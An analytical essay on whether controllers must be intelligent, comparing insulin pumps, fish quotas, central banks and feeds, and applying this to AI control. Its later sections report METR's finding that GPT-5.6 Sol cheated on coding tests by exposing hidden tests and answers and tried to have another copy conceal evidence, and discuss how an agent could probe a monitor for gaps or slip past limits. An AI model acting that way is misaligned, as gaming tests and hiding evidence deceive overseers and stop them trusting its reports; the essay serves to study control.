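Monitors that miss slow or widely spread harm usually measure the wrong thing or detect the harm too late. The same two weaknesses explain much of the difference between the six cases. Fishing has two rows in the table because Canada's cod quotas and the tuna commission's rule had such different outcomes.

| Controller | What does it measure? | How late is the feedback? | Where is the model? | Who adapts? | What happened? |
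|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Glucose | Minutes for a reading, hours for a dose's full effect | Mostly design time, often with a short forecast at run time | Users, a little | More time in range in randomized trials |
| Cod quota before 1992 | Landed fish, surveys and catch rates | Several years | A new assessment for each quota | Crews | Collapse |
| Tuna rule since 2011 | Catch rates and young fish, later also kinship | About two years, then a three-year quota | Mostly simulations at design time | Crews and member countries | Growth from about 5% to 28% of the original stock |
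| Interest rate | Inflation and an estimated output gap | A year or more | Simulations, plus a committee's forecasts | Nearly everyone | Long calm, with failures in 2008 and 2021 |
| Trading halts and limits | Prices, or a firm's own orders | Milliseconds | Thresholds set at design time | Traders | One crash probably stopped, trouble in 2015 and in China |
| Remedies for pricing software | Data that the software uses, or price cuts | Immediate for a platform, years for a law | Economic theory at design time | Pricing programs | Lower prices, so far only in simulation |
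| Feeds and chat assistants | Comments, ratings and time spent | Seconds for engagement, years for many harms | A run-time forecast of engagement | Publishers, parties, users and the assistant itself | More outrage, and flattery that OpenAI withdrew within days |

### The pattern and its exceptions

The controllers with the best records measured something that continued to reflect the harm closely as people adapted. Glucose levels and genetic measurements of tuna continued to reflect it, but the cod fleet's catch rates and Facebook's comment counts did not.

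How much a delay in measurement mattered depended on how fast the harm grew. The tuna stock changes slowly enough for a late measurement to be useful, whereas a feed's quick feedback measures engagement rather than the harm.

Controllers that used more intelligence at run time did not consistently get better results. Canada's cod quotas involved more judgment than the tuna formula, and Facebook's feed ran a far more powerful program than any insulin pump, but both had worse results. In other cases, human judgment seems to have helped. The Fed was probably right to depart from the Taylor rule after the crash of 1987, and people noticed the flattery in GPT-4o that OpenAI's tests had missed.

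The table doesn't show whether anyone wanted to act on what the controller found. Facebook's managers and Canada's ministers both had reasons to discount bad news, so a more intelligent monitor would have helped little in either case. The tuna commission largely avoided this problem by agreeing on a formula before its members knew what quotas it would produce.

China's trading halt is the clearest exception to the pattern. It measured prices exactly and without delay but failed within days, possibly because investors rushed to sell before it could lock them in. The central banks are also an exception, since they kept inflation low for long periods even though the output gap is partly a guess and nearly everyone adapts. They managed this because inflation is easier to control when people expect a bank to fight it.

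Seven cases are too few to establish a pattern firmly, and only the pump has evidence from randomized trials. People also tend to install simple controllers where they expect them to work, so these cases may make such controllers look better than they are.

Whether a controller worked also depends on whose goals count. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that one group may be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it. By that definition, Facebook's 2018 ranking was a partial success for the company and a failure for many of the people who read the feed.

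### Why few variables can be enough

A controller with few measurements can manage a system of many parts if only a few variables matter at the scale it is responsible for. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon explained why this might be common. He took up Weaver's idea of organized complexity and described nearly decomposable systems, in which parts strongly affect others in their own group but only weakly affect other groups.

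His example is a building that loses no heat to the outside. Well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees, the next has cubicles at 20 and 30, and temperature differences halve every half hour within a room but every day between rooms. After three hours, the cubicles in each room are within 0.2 degrees of each other, but the rooms still differ by about 9 degrees. After a week, the rooms are within 0.1 degrees of each other.

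Someone who manages the building from day to day therefore needs one thermometer per room, and more would add almost nothing. In general, each group in such a system behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the other groups in the long run only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature.

Simon thought economies have roughly this structure. The price of a commodity depends mainly on the prices and quantities of a few others, together with aggregates such as the average price level. This may partly explain why a central bank can guide an economy by tracking inflation, without following millions of separate prices. He made one exception for household consumption, which is strongly linked to most industries.

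Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, yet they are common in nature. He explained this with a story about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. One must assemble a whole watch without a break, or it falls apart. The other builds stable units of ten parts and combines those. If each has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted while adding a part, the first finishes 44 watches in every million attempts. Simon estimated that the first watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. An exact calculation gives about 2,000, which supports the argument equally well. Complex things that evolved had to be built from stable parts because they would not otherwise have had time to form.

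*Simon on complexity* (2013) cautions that Simon's 1962 account leaves out non-linear causes, which make it harder to separate one group's influence from another's. A weak link can also matter a great deal if it pushes something past a threshold, as when one stop order triggers the next.

The other reason is that an economy full of AI agents might be less decomposable than the one in which today's simple controllers developed. Simon explained the loose links between social groups partly by the fact that a person can hold only one conversation at a time. A chat assistant can hold millions, and copies of one buying agent can respond to the same news in a thousand mills at once.

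### Short descriptions of systems without short cuts

The only way to learn the state of a computationally irreducible system after a million steps is to work through all million steps. If economies were like that, a controller with a short rule might seem bound to fail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether such systems could still have simple descriptions at a larger scale.

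They used elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and at every step a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values and the rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Some produce patterns that look random.

To coarse-grain an automaton, they divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with a single symbol, which loses information. They then looked for a new rule that kept the simplified row correct:

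simplify (original row after N steps) = new rule applied once to simplify (original row).

The equation must hold exactly, for every possible starting row.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. Its details look random, but three 1s in a row can arise only from five 1s in a row. A stretch of 1s therefore loses a cell at each end in every step, and no new stretch of three or more forms. If a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three cells are 1, a very simple rule predicts the blocks perfectly. A stretch of 31 1s shrinks to one cell after 15 steps, whatever the cells around it do.

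In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a simpler description at a large enough scale. They coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules, but did not know whether they failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for some deeper reason.

The result for irreducible systems is weaker than the total suggests. Only one of the 256 rules, rule 110, was known for certain to be irreducible, and the simple description found for it is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so an observer who watches only for that pattern can correctly predict that it will be absent after the first step, but learns nothing else about the system.

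A simpler description of a system may exist and still omit everything people care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld say that what counts as redundant depends on which aspects of the system someone wants to keep. Facebook's score, for example, was short and predictable but left out much of what mattered to users.

*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) applies the result to the social sciences and suggests that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description. That is encouraging, but unlike the cells of an automaton, which follow one fixed rule, banks and fishing crews change their rules when they learn how somebody is describing them.

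### Rich inside, simple outside

A controller can be complicated inside and still have a simple output. *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* (Giardini, Hardy and da Cunha, 2026) describes simulated groups of 100 agents moving across a plane. Each agent used a small neural network to decide how far to turn, based on the positions of its nearest neighbours. An evolutionary process favoured agents that stayed close to their neighbours. Across 3,024 simulations, the researchers varied the field of view, turning limit, noise level and number of neighbours.

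Groups that moved in a more orderly way had networks with more varied internal activity (a correlation of 0.66 between variety and order among neighbours). Their networks' outputs were also closer to a straight-line function of their inputs (a correlation of −0.81 between departure from a straight line and order).

The study is a preprint that no journal has reviewed, and it reports correlations, so it can't show that either property causes order. The link between simple outputs and order also appeared in networks that had not evolved, while the link between a rich interior and order appeared only after evolution. The rich interior consisted of eight artificial neurons, which is far from general intelligence. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a controller by its output alone. The Fed, for example, sets one number but relies on a large staff and a committee of experts to choose it.

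A controller may also become simpler once the agent has finished learning. Langer and Ay (2022), in *Outsourcing Control requires Control Complexity*, simulated agents that had to drive around a racetrack without touching the walls. Agents that started with an accurate model of their surroundings needed almost no involvement from their controller. Those that had to learn the model combined a lot of information in the controller at first and, if they succeeded, less later. When the researchers prevented the controller from combining information, the agents could barely learn.

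The tuna commission's short formula also came out of years of analysis. But a controller simplified in this way is fitted to the conditions people learned from, and if those change, someone has to be able to learn again.

### Limits on what the agent may do

The milling company's cap on orders and the pump's limit on active insulin both restrict an agent without requiring a prediction of how it will affect the wider system, so the premise that a controller must foresee harm doesn't apply to them. Such limits work best when one quantity limits everything the agent can do, as with the pump.

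A simple controller works less well when harmless steps combine into something harmful. A buying agent might be allowed to buy wheat, rent storage and publish market forecasts, all of which are ordinary business. In a dry year, the agent could fill the local warehouses, publish a forecast of shortage and sell the wheat at the higher price. An engineer could test 50 permitted actions one by one in an afternoon, but there are 50^5, or more than 312 million, possible sequences of five.

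A limit on a total prevents order splitting, but not harm from how different actions combine. The company could end this particular scheme by forbidding the agent to rent storage.

That safety costs money. Suppose storage saves the mill 200,000 euros a year but carries a 1% chance each year of a scheme that would cost the region 50 million. The expected harm is 500,000 euros a year, so the region is better off with the ban. But the mill bears little of that harm and loses the whole saving, so it will be tempted to lift the ban, particularly if its competitors never had one. Companies are likely to be most eager to remove the strictest limits on capable agents.

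### Checking an answer instead of finding it

Some answers are far easier to check than to find. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar trying combinations at random needs about fifty billion billion attempts on average, but anyone can check a proposed combination in a single attempt. Similarly, a weak controller could supervise an AI that is much better at finding answers, as long as it can check each one.

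Checking mathematical proofs is the best example of a simple controller that works. If an AI writes a proof in a formal language, a fairly small program can check every step mechanically, without information about how the AI found the proof. Flattery and persistence have no effect on the program, and the length of the proof hardly matters.

An economic policy offers nothing comparable to check. The effects of an interest rate come late and are mixed with those of wars and harvests, and nobody can observe the same year with a different rate. An AI could prove that its policy keeps inflation low in a particular model of the economy, but even a flawless proof would not show that the model is right, so the policy could still be harmful.

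Between these extremes, people can check parts of an answer, such as whether a budget adds up or a buying plan stays within the law. In a second version of the safe, a faulty dial clicks at the right setting, so the burglar needs only about 500 attempts. Reliable signs of partial success make a hard problem manageable for the overseer too. But people usually find out which signs are reliable only after an agent has tried to satisfy them.

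### Narrow programs that predict well

Narrow programs have learned to predict some of the organized complexity in living cells. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of many proteins from the order of their amino acids. The shape depends on how thousands of atoms pull on each other, so a simple average can't predict it. AlphaFold is large and took great effort to train, but it can't plan, hold a conversation or reason about anything outside its field. Its success is strong evidence that handling organized complexity can require only narrow competence, not general intelligence.

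A similar program might forecast the effect of every wheat order and block the dangerous ones, but its forecasts will become less accurate as traders learn about them and change their orders. This is the Lucas critique again. Protein prediction avoids the problem because a protein does not change its shape when someone predicts it.

The agent may also search for orders that the program misjudges. If the program misses 1% of harmful orders, and an agent can try 500 different versions and see which ones pass, the chance that at least one gets through is

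1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99%,

assuming the misses are independent. A very simple rule helps here. If the company suspends the agent after the first blocked order, the chance that a harmful order gets through before the suspension falls back to 1%. But an agent that could build its own copy of the forecasting program would be able to do its searching in private, and then the rule would protect nobody.

### Agents more capable than their controllers

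None of the six cases involved an agent more capable overall than the people who designed its controller. Fishing crews and bankers knew their own trades better than the officials who regulated them, but were only about as intelligent. Some crews and banks still found ways around their limits. An AI more capable than its controller's designers could probably find more ways around its limits, and find them sooner.

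This happened to a measurement in the summer of 2026. METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

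The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In some intermediate submissions, it hid code that revealed the secret tests used for scoring. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on how the testers scored these attempts.

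| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Based on other benchmarks and the general trend, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

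The score was a simple controller's measurement, and it stopped reflecting what the testers wanted to know, much as catch rates stopped reflecting the number of cod. The cod fleet distorted its measurement without trying to, whereas the model did so by finding faults in the test. That skill should improve with general ability, so a controller that relies on a measurable sign of harm is likely to become less reliable as the agent becomes more capable.

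The testers detected much of the cheating. METR finds this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch more serious misbehaviour, because the model's faults were fairly obvious. OpenAI had also shared reports of incidents, including the model's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR adds that it might worry more if future models showed far fewer such faults, since they might have learned to hide them. A fall in violations alone would therefore not show whether the agent had improved or the monitor was missing more. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change any conclusion.

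Limits on an agent's means should carry over better than measurements of its results. An agent with only 10,000 euros in its bank account can't spend more than that, however capable it is. But the limit fails if the agent can earn money elsewhere or persuade an employee to open a second account, and a more capable agent will have more of these options. So the pump's limit is a good model for an AI only while people know every way the AI can affect the world.

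Chin and colleagues distinguish levels of control and observe that people can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one. The milling company might no longer understand why its agent buys from one farm and not another, but still be sure of having enough flour and of being able to stop the agent. The company could also keep control at the low level and lose it at the higher one, if it approved every order but slowly became unable to run the mill without the agent.

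### Whether small errors must compound

A more radical argument is that no controller can hold a sufficiently advanced AI in the long run, however intelligent the controller is and even if the AI starts out with good goals. The AI's actions have side effects that nobody can fully predict. Some of these change the AI itself, or the factories and networks that maintain it. Changes that help its parts survive and spread will tend to persist, as in evolution, whether or not anyone intended them. The AI's surroundings would gradually come to suit machines better than people. According to this argument, greater intelligence would not solve the problem, because a larger AI also has more parts whose effects somebody has to track.

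The usual reply is that small errors don't have to build up. Engineers keep failure rates low in very complicated systems by adding backups, running machines well below their limits and correcting faults as they appear. An intelligent AI that wanted to stay within bounds should be better at this than people are.

A simple equation shows what the two sides disagree about:

next error = current error × (1 + growth) × (1 − share corrected) + new error.

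If errors grow by 10% per step and the controller removes 20% of them, each step multiplies the existing error by 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. With one unit of new error per step, the total levels off at 1 ÷ 0.12, or about 8 units. If the controller removes only 5%, the multiplier is 1.045 and the total grows without limit. To prove that errors compound, one must therefore show that the correction is too weak to offset their growth, not just that it is imperfect.

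The radical argument is stronger if some errors escape correction completely. If the controller can't detect 1% of the original error, that part grows by 10% per step and is as large as the whole original error after 49 steps, no matter how well the controller corrects the rest. Selection would favour these undetected errors because they survive.

Cancer is a real example of selection against a controller, because cells that escape the body's controls multiply as a result. Yet most bodies suppress it for decades, which suggests that such selection doesn't have to overcome a controller quickly. Among the six cases, a pump's dosing errors usually die out, whereas Canada's overfishing of cod led to more overfishing.

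Whether a controller works depends a lot on whether an error can grow large without being noticed. In an aircraft, a large error is unlikely to stay hidden for long, because engineers know what a fault is and inspectors know where to look. Accidents still happen when several small oversights coincide at a point nobody was checking. In a whole economy, people may not even agree on what counts as an error.

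Defenders of the radical argument also say that nobody can know in advance which side effects matter, so a controller can't safely ignore any of them. This is a serious problem for a controller that must work unchanged for centuries, but less so for one that people can revise, since they only have to notice that something new matters before it does irreversible damage. The argument depends on the claim that the control required always exceeds the control available. Nobody has measured either quantity for any AI, so this claim is a conjecture, as is the belief that engineering will always keep up.

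### Which conclusion the cases support

"The controller must be intelligent" can mean four things, the weakest of which is that a controller needs some model of the system. The cases support this weakest claim well, since every controller that worked relied on knowledge people had built in beforehand, even if it was only that stop orders can trigger each other.

Some controllers need narrow competence at run time, such as the ability to forecast, but not all do. Many insulin pumps forecast glucose, and a central bank would do badly if it looked only at last year's inflation. But the tuna commission sets its quotas without forecasting their effect on the ocean, and fleets with a strong incentive to take more fish have mostly stayed within bounds. Forecasting seems necessary where harm grows faster than measurements of it arrive, unless an earlier sign or a limit on the agent's means can take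 its place.

The claim that the controller needs general intelligence survives only in a weaker form, in which someone must be able to notice that the world has changed but need not judge every action. All the controllers that lasted had such people. They changed the blocked tube, checked the tuna data each year for signs that the formula no longer applied, and set new trading thresholds after a crash. They rarely had to act, and the tuna committee has not yet overruled its formula, but no case shows that a rule can do without them.

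The six cases show that short rules can restrain people as clever as the rule-makers, in one line of business and with penalties for those who get caught. They don't test whether a controller must be as intelligent as a more capable AI working against it. GPT-5.6 Sol made its testers' standard measurement unreliable even though it was not more capable than they were in every respect.
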